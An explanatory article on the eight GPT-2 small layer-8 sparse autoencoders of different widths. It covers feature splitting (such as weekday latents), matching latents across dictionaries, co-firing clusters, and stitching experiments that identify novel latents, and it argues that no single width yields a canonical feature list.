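# Feature splitting, meta-autoencoders and non-canonical latents in the GPT-2 small width series

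## What are the eight GPT-2 small dictionaries, and what would a canonical feature list be?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms people can follow, use SAEs to work out what a language model represents as it processes text. They must choose an SAE's width, the number of directions in its dictionary, before training it, and the method gives no guidance about the right choice. In 2024 Joseph Bloom trained eight SAEs on the same activations of the language model GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. The SAEs differ in almost nothing else, so comparing them isolates the effect of width.

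Bussmann and Leask published the first such comparison in an informal forum post, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, including Bloom, extended it in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They concluded that no single width is likely to give a "canonical" list of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic.

### The model and its neurons

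GPT-2 small is the smallest of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI released in 2019. It is very weak by current standards, but interpretability researchers have studied it for years and know it well. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of 768 numbers for each token. Each of the 12 layers in turn adds its output to that vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a prediction of the next token.

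All eight SAEs read the residual stream at the input to layer 8. The code numbers layers from zero, so eight of GPT-2 small's twelve layers have written to the stream by this point. The stream should hold many features this late in the network without being devoted entirely to predicting the next token.

Interpreting a network one neuron at a time mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. These combinations can overlap without much confusion if any one text involves only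 a few features.

Bricken and colleagues also give a toy calculation in which a neuron ends up with mixed meanings even without superposition. There are four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, and each has a different correct next token. The network has a single neuron, which is either on or off. The network's cross-entropy loss is the average penalty for giving the correct token a low probability.

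- If the neuron fires on A alone, the network is right whenever A occurs and guesses among three tokens otherwise. The loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If it fires on both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training favours the neuron with two meanings because it gives a lower loss. Bricken and colleagues had first hoped to train networks in which each neuron had one meaning. They gave that up because of results like this, and instead decomposed the activations of an already trained network.

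Their dictionary entries for a one-layer model were much easier to interpret than its neurons. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated one entry. The neuron that tracked this entry most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A blinded annotator, one of the authors, scored neurons and entries for interpretability on a scale that went up to 14, and the median was 0 for neurons and 12 for entries.

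Those experiments were on neurons inside a layer. The case for looking at other directions is at least as strong in the residual stream, because it has only 768 coordinates and nothing in the architecture ties any of them to a single meaning.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$, here 768 numbers long, and computes one number for every entry in the dictionary:

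$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

The encoder subtracts a fixed offset from its input, measures how strongly the remainder matches each entry's encoder weights, adds a bias, and sets every negative result to zero (this last step is called ReLU). The entries are called latents, and a latent is active on a token when its result is above zero. Leask and colleagues write the encoder without the subtraction, which is equivalent because $b_{\text{enc}}$ can absorb the offset.

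The decoder then builds an approximation of the original vector:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation.

Training adjusts all the weights to reduce a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The reconstruction term is the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The L1 penalty is the sum of the latents' activations, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher sets. Without the penalty, a dictionary of 768 or more latents could reproduce the input by activating hundreds of them at once, which wouldn't help anyone understand what the vector contained. The penalty discourages this because it grows with every activation. An SAE could still keep the penalty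 low by combining tiny activations with very long decoder directions, so Bricken and colleagues fix the length of each $d_i$ at 1.

The penalty also makes latents underestimate the strength of what they represent. Suppose there is one latent and the activation lies exactly along its direction $d$ with strength $s$. The loss $(s-a)^2 + \lambda a$ is smallest when the latent's value is $a = s - \lambda/2$, which is $\lambda/2$ below the true strength. If $s$ is below $\lambda/2$, the latent stays off. Researchers would prefer to limit the number of active latents, but that count does not change smoothly as the weights change, so gradient-based training cannot use it directly. They use the sum of the activations as a workable substitute.

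Two measurements summarise the outcome. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token, and mean squared error (MSE) measures how far the reconstruction is from the activation. Lower is better for both, other things equal, but you can usually lower one by letting the other rise.

An encoder this simple can't always find the best sparse combination of directions for a given vector. Solving that problem exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, and the encoder attempts it in a single step. Bricken and colleagues accepted this weakness partly because SAEs scale to very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot use.

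A latent is an entry in an SAE's dictionary, while a feature is a property of the input that the model represents. Researchers hope that latents match features, but they have no list to check against. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that the training loss is therefore only a substitute for the real goal. Scoring well on both terms of the loss does not show that the latents mean anything.

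### The eight training runs

Bloom had already published twelve SAEs for GPT-2 small in February 2024, each with about 25,000 latents and each reading the residual stream at a different layer. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) describes how they were trained. The width series followed in July, according to the release list on the *GPT2-Small* page of Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents. Bloom used the same method for both sets, according to the release page for the series, *Feature Splitting SAEs*.

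Each SAE was trained on 300 million tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, split into sequences of at most 128 tokens. The L1 coefficient was $8\times10^{-5}$ and the learning rate $4\times10^{-4}$ at every width. Bloom's training log, *Jbloom's workspace*, also lists the same random seed and a batch size of 4,096 for all eight, or about 73,000 training steps each. The narrowest dictionary took just under two hours to train and the widest about seven.

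Bloom also used ghost gradients to revive dead latents, which never fire and so otherwise receive no training signal. Ghost gradients add a loss term that pushes these latents towards the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The February code had an error in this term. Bloom found that the resulting SAEs were still good, but that a correct version left fewer latents dead. It is unclear whether the width series used corrected code, though the term was zero at the last logged step of all eight runs.

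Each dictionary below is named for its width. The measurements come from Leask and colleagues, except for the percentage drops, which are calculated from the slightly more precise MSE values in Bussmann and Leask.

| Dictionary | L0 | MSE | Drop in MSE from previous width | Cross-entropy recovered (zero baseline) | Cross-entropy recovered (mean baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | – | 0.915 | 0.876 |
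| GPT2-1536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 18% | 0.942 | 0.915 |
| GPT2-3072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 15% | 0.955 | 0.937 |
| GPT2-6144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 14% | 0.965 | 0.949 |
| GPT2-12288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 11% | 0.971 | 0.958 |
| GPT2-24576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 9% | 0.975 | 0.963 |
| GPT2-49152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 9% | 0.978 | 0.967 |
| GPT2-98304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 5% | 0.980 | 0.970 |

Cross-entropy recovered measures how well GPT-2 still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. A score of 1 means GPT-2 predicts as well as before, and 0 means it does no better than when the activation is replaced with zeros or its average value.

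The scores in the zero column overstate how good the reconstructions are. Replacing the activations at layer 8 with zeros raises GPT-2's loss to about 11.3, which is worse than the 10.8 it would get by giving all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary equal probability. Almost any reconstruction scores above 0.9 against such a poor baseline. The model's normal loss on this kind of text is about 3.3, so the 8.5% that GPT2-768 fails to recover adds roughly 0.7 to the loss. Even the widest dictionary, GPT2-98304, loses some information the model uses, since the 2% it fails to recover adds roughly 0.16. For comparison, one commenter on Bloom's February post guessed that an increase of 0.3 is about the difference between a model with 2.8 billion parameters and one with 410 million. Another commenter thought this was probably about right but noted that the datasets and tokenizers differ.

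### What the table tells us about width

MSE falls by 58% as width increases 128-fold, with most of the drop coming early. Going from 768 to 1,536 latents lowers MSE by 0.50, whereas the last doubling adds 49,152 latents and lowers it by less than 0.07. The reduction per added latent is nearly 500 times smaller in the last doubling than in the first. The latents added later may still be useful, since a latent for something rare can work very well and barely change an average over all tokens.

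L0, by contrast, rises from 35 to 42 over the first two doublings of dictionary size and then stays between 42 and 44. A token therefore uses about as many latents in a dictionary of 3,072 as in one of 98,304, so the average latent fires less often as the dictionary grows. It fires on about one token in 22 in GPT2-768 and about one in 2,240 in GPT2-98304.

L0 and MSE can both change under a fixed L1 coefficient, which sets only how heavily activation is penalized relative to reconstruction error. Both change between GPT2-768 and GPT2-3072, so some of the improvement in MSE over that range may come from using more latents per token. A commenter on Bussmann and Leask's post recommended always judging the two numbers together, as a trade-off frontier, because a run with better MSE and worse L0 can easily be mistaken for progress. The problem largely goes away from width 3,072 onwards. L0 hardly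 changes while MSE drops from 1.89 to 1.14, so that improvement has to come from the larger choice of directions.

The training log, unlike the table, gives reconstruction errors that can be compared directly with the penalty. They are on a different scale from the MSE above because the code divided the squared error by the size of the activation. In GPT2-768 the final reconstruction term was 0.0250 and the penalty was 0.0126. In GPT2-98304 they were 0.0094 and 0.0117. The penalty barely shrank, but its share of the loss rose from a third to more than half. A rearrangement of latents that lowers total activation therefore has a relatively larger effect on the loss in a wide dictionary than in a narrow one, even though the coefficient is the same.

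Bloom also held the amount of training data constant at 300 million tokens, so latents in the wider dictionaries had fewer examples on average. At the firing rates above, the average latent would fire nearly 14 million times during training in GPT2-768. In GPT2-98304 it would fire about 134,000 times, and the rarest latents would fire far less often. Some of the flattening at the wide end could come from latents that had too few examples to train fully.

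The February SAE for layer 8 has the same width and listed settings as GPT2-24576, but its L0 is 65.5 rather than 42.9, so figures for one should not be used for the other. Readers who tested the February SAEs also found that reconstruction got markedly worse beyond the first 128 tokens of a text, the length used in training. The width series used the same training length, so its scores are best taken as applying only to short passages.

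### What "canonical" means

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. To see how a list can fail each condition, suppose a model represents just two things about an animal, its species (cat, dog or horse) and its colour (black, white or brown).

A list with entries for cat, dog, black, white and brown is not complete, because no combination of them describes a horse.

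A list of nine entries, "black cat", "white cat" and so on up to "brown horse", covers every animal. It is also sparser than a list of six separate properties, since describing each animal takes one entry instead of two. But it is not atomic, because "black cat" divides into two simpler parts that each mean something alone.

A feature list is not unique if another list would work equally well. Suppose the model also stores the animal's location as a point on a map. Distances north and east describe every point, and so do distances northeast and northwest. Neither pair omits anything or has simpler parts than the other, so neither is the only correct list.

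A monosemantic latent responds to a single coherent concept, but it may not be atomic. For example, a latent that fires only on black cats is monosemantic, yet it is a compound if the model represents "black" and "cat" separately. Most of the evidence in favour of SAEs, including the annotator's scores above, comes from looking at when latents fire and which tokens they promote. This evidence supports the claim that latents are monosemantic but doesn't show whether they are atomic. To investigate that, Leask and colleagues built the meta-SAE, an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions.

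### The hope for "true features"

The idea that a large enough dictionary might reach a canonical list goes back to Bricken and colleagues. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons and noticed feature splitting, in which several more specific latents in a wider dictionary replace one broad latent. They conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features" that the method would return if the dictionary could be arbitrarily large. On this view, a narrow dictionary covers everything the true features cover, but less specifically, so it can serve as a summary and its exact width is not very important.

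They had some evidence that the latents were more than artefacts of one training run. When they trained two copies of the model from different random starting points and gave each its own dictionary, the median correlation between a latent and its closest counterpart in the other dictionary was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The two dictionaries agreed fairly well but were far from identical.

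Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really made of features or whether features are just a convenient description. They also allowed that the "correct number of features" might not be well defined. Some features could be continuous families, closer to a curve or a surface than to a single direction, and a family like that has no natural division into a finite number of latents. Ever wider dictionaries would keep splitting it more finely, without end.

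If the strong form of the conjecture is right, the eight GPT-2 dictionaries should converge. Past some width, extra latents would capture no new features, existing latents would stop splitting, and none would break down into simpler parts. The shrinking gains in MSE are not enough to establish convergence, because they would look much the same if wider dictionaries were dividing continuous families into ever smaller pieces or adding latents for an endless supply of rare features. Distinguishing these possibilities requires comparing the latents themselves.

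## What happens to a latent as the dictionary gets wider?

A latent often splits into several narrower ones, which Bricken and colleagues named feature splitting in 2023. Their best-known example involves base64, a way of writing any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every token of such strings. The dictionary of 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

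One of the three fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. These two predicted nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gave much less weight to digits. Bricken and colleagues think this is because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so the character after a single-digit token is unlikely to be another digit. They saw no obvious pattern in the third latent until they noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. It fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary text.

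The split was encouraging because nobody had been looking for different kinds of base64 string. Narrower latents can also differ in what they predict. A latent for "the" in mathematical writing promoted words such as "denominator" and "theorem", while a narrower latent in a wider dictionary, for "the" in machine learning text, promoted "dataset" and "classifier". These cases fit the conjecture that wider dictionaries approach one ideal list, since each split reveals a finer distinction that matters to the model's predictions.

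### Matching latents across dictionaries

Training puts latents in an arbitrary order, so latent 0 in one dictionary has nothing to do with latent 0 in another. To follow a latent through the GPT-2 series, you need a way to decide which latents correspond. Leask and colleagues compare decoder directions. For a latent with direction $d_i$ in the wider dictionary, they calculate its cosine similarity with every direction $d'_j$ in the narrower one and keep the highest value:

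$$m_i = \max_j \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert \, \lVert d'_j \rVert}$$

This maximum cosine similarity is 1 if some latent in the narrower dictionary points in the same direction, and 0 if the closest one is at a right angle. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so even 0.3 is well above chance.

Decoder directions are a better basis than encoder weights for comparing latents across widths. A latent's decoder direction is what it contributes to the reconstruction when it fires. As Bussmann and Leask explain, training shapes encoder weights to avoid interference from other latents as well as to detect a feature. The amount of interference depends on what else is in the dictionary, so the same feature could have quite different encoder weights at two widths.

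The measure is not symmetric. Comparing GPT2-1536 with GPT2-768 gives 1,536 values, one for each latent in the wider dictionary, and the reverse comparison gives 768. Closest matches also need not be mutual. If a weekday latent splits into seven latents for single days, all seven may have it as their closest match, but only one of them can be its closest match.

Bricken and colleagues had matched latents by their activations instead. They calculated the cosine similarity between two latents' activations twice, once over the tokens where the first latent fires and once over the tokens where the second fires, and kept the larger value. Restricting the tokens makes a big difference when one latent is much narrower than the other. Suppose one latent fires equally strongly on all seven days of the week, which are equally common, and another fires only on Mondays. Their similarity is $1/\sqrt{7}$,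 or 0.38, over all tokens, but 1 over Mondays alone.

Comparing decoder directions takes much less compute because it doesn't require running text through the model. Leask and colleagues checked the two measures against each other on GPT2-768 and GPT2-1536. Where the decoder cosine was above 0.5, one measure accounted for 87% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.87). This is good support for using decoder directions to identify close matches, but some real splits may have cosines below 0.5.

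To see why, suppose that the direction of a broad latent is the average of $n$ narrower ones, and that any two of the narrower ones have cosine $c$. The cosine between the broad latent and each narrower one is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)c}{n}}$$

Leask and colleagues count two GPT-2 latents as matching when their cosine is above 0.7. When a latent splits in two, both products match the original even if they are at right angles to each other. The products of a three-way split need a cosine of about 0.24 with each other to pass, and those of a seven-way split need about 0.41. If seven single-day latents were all at right angles, each would have a cosine of just 0.38 with the weekday latent, even though the activation measure would score each one as a perfect match with it. The cosine test can therefore mistake the products of a seven-way split for unrelated latents.

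### One to one, one to many, many to one

Leask and colleagues turn these matches into a graph by linking a latent in the narrower dictionary to one in the wider dictionary whenever their cosine is above the cut-off. In each linked pair, Bussmann and Leask call the narrower dictionary's latent the parent and the wider dictionary's latent the child.

Some latents hardly change. Latent 0 in GPT2-768 and latent 1290 in GPT2-1536 have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Both fire strongly on the word "with" and promote similar next tokens.

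Other parents have several children, as feature splitting predicts. Bussmann and Leask count 879 latents in GPT2-1536 with at least one link to GPT2-768. At most 768 of these could be one-to-one matches, so some must share a parent.

Surprisingly, some latents in a wider dictionary have several parents in a narrower one, so the dictionaries don't form a tree. If widening a dictionary only split latents, each latent in the wider dictionary would have exactly one parent. You could then read GPT2-98304 as a more detailed version of GPT2-768, just as a map of towns is a more detailed version of a map of counties.

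Leask and colleagues suggest that these latents are either interpolations between their parents or compositions of them. A composed latent might stand for "blue square" where the narrower dictionary has separate latents for "blue" and "square", which would count against the hope that wider dictionaries get closer to atomic features. Bricken and colleagues had already seen something similar when they traced latents for technical writing through three dictionaries. Some latents merged as well as split, and the team described the structure as "more complex than a tree".

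The graph probably misses many compositions, and some of the children with two parents may not be compositions. If "blue" and "square" are at right angles, a latent's squared cosines with them add up to at most 1, so both cosines can exceed the 0.7 needed for a link only if the latent is an almost equal mixture of the two with very little else in it. A latent with a cosine of 0.8 with "blue" and 0.6 with "square" would be linked only to "blue" and would look like an ordinary child. An equal mixture of three parts at right angles would have a cosine of 0.58 with each and no links. When two parents already point in similar directions, as latents for related uses of a word might, a latent can easily be linked to both. Establishing what a latent is made of takes a different method, such as the meta-SAE.

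### From one weekday latent to ten

The days of the week are a useful test because it is clear in advance what a complete split should look like. *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream SAEs* (2024), a forum post that uses the same eight dictionaries, reports one weekday latent in GPT2-768, which fires strongly on every day, and ten in GPT2-98304. Seven of the ten fire on a single day each, and three still fire on all seven days.

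The post counts a latent as specific to one day if that day was the most active token in each of the latent's 20 strongest examples. Such a latent could still fire weakly on other days. The post then applies principal component analysis to the decoder directions of these single-day latents to find the axes along which they vary most. On a plot of the first two components, latents for the same day cluster together even though they come from dictionaries of different widths. The weekday latent from GPT2-768 lies close to the average of the others.

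You would expect this of a broad latent when the dictionary has only one direction for all seven days, since their average is a sensible compromise. As the dictionary grows, training can give each day its own direction, and the error on each day falls.

A commenter on Bussmann and Leask's post had predicted a more gradual split, from one weekday latent to three and then seven, because the model seems to arrange the days around a circle. A circle lies in a plane, and since latent activations can't be negative, it takes at least three directions to reach every part of that plane. A preliminary plot seemed to show exactly three extra points, which turned out to be latents for several days, plotted together with the seven single-day latents from GPT2-49152. These results show no sign of a distinct three-latent stage.

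The three all-day latents in GPT2-98304 also complicate the definition of splitting. Narrower latents have not simply replaced the broad one, since the widest dictionary contains both general and specific latents for the same thing. A list with "Monday", "Tuesday" and three versions of "weekday" is hard to regard as the unique list of the model's calendar features.

Months split in much the same way as days, but years split less cleanly. Only the widest dictionaries have more than a few latents for single years, and most year latents cover a range of years or a pattern such as the beginning and end of decades. When plotted together, the year latents form an arc in chronological order. More specific latents tend to lie further from the centre, with single recent years furthest out and groups of years closer in. Averaging would also produce this arrangement, because the average of several points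 on an arc lies inside it. The series might have no natural stopping point for years because, unlike the seven days of the week, years could be grouped into useful periods in many ways.

### Do the products of a split fire together?

The same commenter asked whether the narrower latents are alternatives, like species in a genus, with only one present at a time, or whether they span a shared space and usually combine, like the red, green and blue of a screen. Latents that span a shared space would often fire on the same token, whereas alternatives rarely would.

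Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024), in *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, measured how often latents fire together in seven of the layer 8 dictionaries, from GPT2-768 to GPT2-49152, over a sample of about two million tokens. To reduce noise, they counted a latent as active only if its activation was above 1.5. For each pair, they compared the observed number of joint activations with the number expected if the two latents fired independently.

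The average pair of latents fires together less often at each increase in width. This drop alone is not very informative, because it would occur even if latents were independent. On a typical token, about one in 490 possible pairs is active in GPT2-768, compared with one in 1.4 million in GPT2-49152. At every width, many pairs fire together much less often than independence predicts and some much more often, but pairs that fire together more often than chance become less common as the dictionary widens.

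Clarke and colleagues also looked for groups of latents that tend to fire together. They scored each pair by its Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one does. They then removed weak links until no connected group had more than 200 latents. In wider dictionaries, these clusters are smaller and contain a smaller share of the latents, though that share eventually levels off. The cut-off for a weak link depends on the dictionary, so cluster sizes are not perfectly comparable across widths.

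None of these averages shows whether latents came from the same split or have no common origin. The individual clusters are more helpful, and they suggest different answers in different cases.

Clarke and colleagues found a cluster of eight weekday latents at layer 0, which is outside the width series. Seven of them fire on one day each, so they are alternatives. Yet the cluster's activations arrange the days in a ring, in the right order. The latents can be alternatives and still share a space because the first property depends on when they fire and the second on where their directions point. The eighth latent looks like a second Tuesday latent when examined alone, so someone labelling latents one at a time would probably mislabel it. In combination with the others, it marks any weekday token that lacks a leading space.

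In two clusters in GPT2-24576, several latents can be active together. One cluster has five latents that fire on the string of characters after the site's name in social media web addresses. Four of them are active over different stretches of the string, so their combined activity gives a rough position, and the fifth responds mainly to lower-case letters. The other cluster separates uses of the word "how", including questions ("How did you guys meet?") and degree ("how difficult this issue is"). Clear examples mostly activate the latents for one use, while an ambiguous phrase such as "how I train you" activates several at once.

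How strongly each latent activates can also matter. In Gemma 2 2B, a larger model from Google, Clarke and colleagues found one latent for "some of" and another for "all of". Phrases like "many of" activate the "some of" latent more strongly than the "all of" latent, while "almost all of" does the reverse. If that range were split into a separate latent for each phrase, the dictionary would no longer show that the phrases lie on a scale.

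*Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* reproduces feature splitting in SAEs trained on text embeddings (vectors that summarise whole documents) rather than on a language model's internal activations. It describes "feature families", hierarchical groups of related concepts, and finds that latents that fire together mostly belong to the same family.

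In wider dictionaries, fewer pairs of latents fire together more often than chance. Clarke's 2024 talk abstract, *Features that Fire Together Wire Together*, gives feature splitting as the likely reason. More specific latents can fire more independently. Clarke's later study with Bhatnagar and Bloom raises another possibility. A narrow dictionary might represent a red circle with a "red" latent and a "circle" latent, which fire together, while a wider one uses a single "red circle" latent. Either change would reduce joint firing, but in the red circle case the wider dictionary's latents look more independent only because it has combined the two parts into one latent.

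Absorption could lower the counts too. A general latent sometimes fails to fire where a more specific latent already carries its content, so a "weekday" latent might not fire on "Monday". The two latents would then look mutually exclusive even though one includes the other. *Broken Latents* studies this problem in toy models whose true features are known. It finds that using the same weights for the encoder and decoder, which had seemed to solve the problem, fails when the SAE has fewer latents than there are true features. So a low rate of joint firing in the GPT-2 series isn't enough to show that two latents represent mutually exclusive things.

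Clarke and colleagues suggest tracking particular kinds of cluster as width increases. The web address cluster might disappear if a wider dictionary has enough latents to give each position its own. A cluster like the one for "how" might instead grow, because more possible meanings would have their own latents and an ambiguous sentence would still activate several of them.

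## Does a wider dictionary find anything the narrower one missed?

If a wider dictionary only split features, the narrower one would still be complete, since a latent for weekdays covers Mondays, just less precisely. But a wider dictionary could also contain latents for things the narrower one leaves out. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work at the AI company Anthropic in which a larger SAE had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent. To look for such latents in the GPT-2 series, they developed stitching, in which they add or swap latents between dictionaries and measure the effect on reconstruction. The effect of adding latents helps show whether the narrower dictionary is complete.

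### How adding a latent works

An SAE's reconstruction is a bias plus a sum of separate contributions, one from each active latent. You can therefore take a set $N$ of latents from the narrower dictionary and a set $W$ from the wider one and add up their contributions:

$$\hat{x} = \alpha\, b'_{\text{dec}} + (1-\alpha)\, b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j \in N} f'_j(x)\, d'_j + \sum_{i \in W} f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad \alpha = \frac{|N|}{|N|+|W|}$$

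Symbols with a prime belong to the narrower dictionary. Each latent keeps its own encoder, so it fires on the same tokens and with the same strength as in its original dictionary. The mixture needs no conversion step because both dictionaries read from and write to the same 768 coordinates.

The weight $\alpha$ blends the two decoder biases according to how many latents each dictionary supplies. The biases of the GPT-2 dictionaries are nearly identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.997 and lengths that differ by less than 0.1%, and Leask and colleagues found that exchanging them had a negligible effect on reconstruction. When Bussmann and Leask add a single latent, they keep the narrower dictionary's bias.

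Whether an added latent helps depends on what the narrower dictionary leaves out. Let $r = x - \hat{x}$ be the part of the activation that it fails to reconstruct on some token. A new latent with activation $f$ and direction $d$ of length 1 changes the squared error by

$$\lVert r - f d \rVert^2 - \lVert r \rVert^2 = f\,\big(f - 2\, r \cdot d\big)$$

Suppose the latent contributes 4 units along its direction. If the reconstruction was missing all 4, adding the latent lowers the squared error by 16. If it was missing none, adding the latent counts the same content twice and raises the squared error by 16. The error stays the same when exactly half of the contribution was missing. The change in MSE is the average of these changes over all tokens.

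### Adding 1,536 latents, one at a time

Bussmann and Leask added each latent of GPT2-1536 to GPT2-768 separately and recorded the change in MSE. Latents with a low maximum cosine similarity to GPT2-768 almost always lowered the error, while those with a close match tended to raise it. They therefore classed latents with a maximum similarity of 0.7 or less as novel latents and the rest as reconstruction latents.

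| Latents of GPT2-1536 | Lowered MSE | Raised MSE | Total | Share that the cut-off predicts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 | 657 | 96% |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 | 879 | 68% |
| All | 909 | 627 | 1,536 | 80% |

The cut-off predicts the direction of the effect for 80% of latents, compared with 59% for a rule that always guesses "lower". It is very reliable for novel latents but much less so for reconstruction latents, almost a third of which improve GPT2-768 despite having a close match there. These figures slightly overstate its accuracy, because Bussmann and Leask chose the cut-off by looking at the same 1,536 latents. They call the choice "somewhat arbitrary" and explain that most latents lower the error below about 0.7 and raise it above that.

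They also note that 0.7 is close to $1/\sqrt{2}$, and a simple case shows why this might matter. Suppose the narrower dictionary covers a feature with only one latent, whose direction has cosine $c$ with the feature's true direction. At best, this leaves a fraction $1 - c^2$ of the feature's squared length unexplained. Adding a latent that represents the feature perfectly makes the total overshoot by the old latent's contribution, which leaves a squared error of $c^2$. The addition helps only if $c^2$ is below one half, or $c$ below 0.707.

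Real dictionaries differ from this case in ways that could explain many of the wrong predictions. The L1 penalty makes latents underestimate what they represent, so a second latent can make up some of the shortfall. If both latents reach only 90% of their ideal strength, the break-even cosine rises to 0.78. A closely matching latent may also fail to fire on some tokens where the added latent fires, so the content is missing there. The opposite error can occur when several latents together cover a feature, even if none of them points in a similar direction. An added latent for that feature then looks novel but mostly repeats what is already there, as some of the 29 may do.

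This last possibility probably matters more in other models. When Leask and colleagues added latents from a 32,768-latent dictionary to a 16,384-latent one, both trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, they found that a cut-off of 0.4 worked better than 0.7. A single match with a cosine of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of a direction's squared length, so other latents presumably supply much of the rest. The general pattern still seems to hold beyond GPT-2. *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, a workshop paper from the same group, reports both kinds of latent in SAEs trained on Pythia-410M, another small language model.

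Novel latents make up 43% of GPT2-1536 (657 of 1,536). The introduction to Bussmann and Leask's post gives a figure of about 35% without naming a pair of dictionaries. That figure could be an average over several pairs or come from a different pair.

Adding all 657 novel latents from GPT2-1536 to GPT2-768 at once cuts the MSE of GPT2-768 by almost 10%, from 2.72 to about 2.45. GPT2-1536 reaches 2.22, so its novel latents provide roughly half of that improvement when added to a dictionary they weren't trained with.

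### The "make sure" latent

Latent 903 in GPT2-1536 fires on the phrase "make sure". The three closest latents in GPT2-768 are one for words like "suggest", "note" and "report" (cosine 0.352), one for "surely", "no doubt" and "probably" (0.301), and one for "protect", "security" and "privacy" (0.299). Each is related to making sure of something, but none is a broader version of the phrase in the way that "weekday" is a broader version of "Monday". If the three directions were orthogonal, they could together account for about 30% of the squared length of the "make sure" direction.

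Bussmann and Leask compared how well the two dictionaries reconstruct tokens on which this latent is active and tokens on which it isn't:

| Tokens | MSE of GPT2-768 | MSE of GPT2-1536 |
|---|---|---|
| "Make sure" latent is off | 2.703 | 2.225 |
| "Make sure" latent is on | 3.292 | 2.518 |
| Rise in error | 0.589 | 0.293 |

The error of GPT2-768 rises by 0.589 on the "make sure" tokens, twice as much as that of GPT2-1536. But GPT2-1536 has a latent for these tokens and still reconstructs them less well than others, so the missing latent can't account for the whole rise in GPT2-768. When the latent is inactive, the error of GPT2-768 is 21% larger than that of GPT2-1536. If the same ratio held when the latent is active, the error of GPT2-768 would be 3.06. The actual error is 3.29, and the difference of 0.23 is a better estimate of how much error the missing latent adds.

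Averaging over all 657 novel latents gives a similar pattern. The comparison somewhat favours the wider dictionary because it includes only tokens where one of that dictionary's latents fires. Running the same comparison on reconstruction latents would show how much of the gap is specific to novel latents.

### Is GPT2-768 incomplete?

The argument that it is incomplete has four premises:

1. Adding a latent without retraining lowers the error only if the reconstruction lacked enough of what the latent contributes.
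2. Hundreds of latents from GPT2-1536 lower the error of GPT2-768.
3. Some of these latents stand for features that GPT-2 represents and that GPT2-768 has no latent for.
4. A list that lacks some of the model's features is incomplete.

The algebra above establishes the first premise, the experiment establishes the second, and the fourth is a definition. The argument therefore depends on whether the added latents represent missing features.

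One reason for doubt is that latents from a seven-way split can look novel, as the weekday example showed, and adding them would also lower the error. If the single-day latents are at right angles and "weekday" is their average, the weekday latent captures only one seventh of the squared length of the Monday direction. Adding the Monday latent then cuts the unexplained part from six sevenths to one seventh. Neither the cosine nor the change in MSE distinguishes this case from one where the narrower dictionary omits the feature entirely.

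Leask and colleagues conclude that smaller SAEs have higher error partly because they miss some information entirely, not only because their latents are too coarse. The count of 657 latents doesn't establish this by itself, because an unknown number of them could come from many-way splits. Examples like "make sure", whose nearest neighbours are about other things, are better evidence. Even if all 657 came from splits, the smaller dictionary could still be incomplete in a weaker sense. If GPT-2 represents each day separately, a dictionary with a latent for "weekday" but none for "Monday" lacks one of the model's features.

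Compositions are a smaller concern. An equal mixture of three properties whose directions are at right angles would also count as novel, but if GPT2-768 already has a latent for each property, adding the mixture would count all three twice and raise the error. Only 29 of the 657 novel latents raise the error, so compositions that GPT2-768 already reconstructs well must be rare among them.

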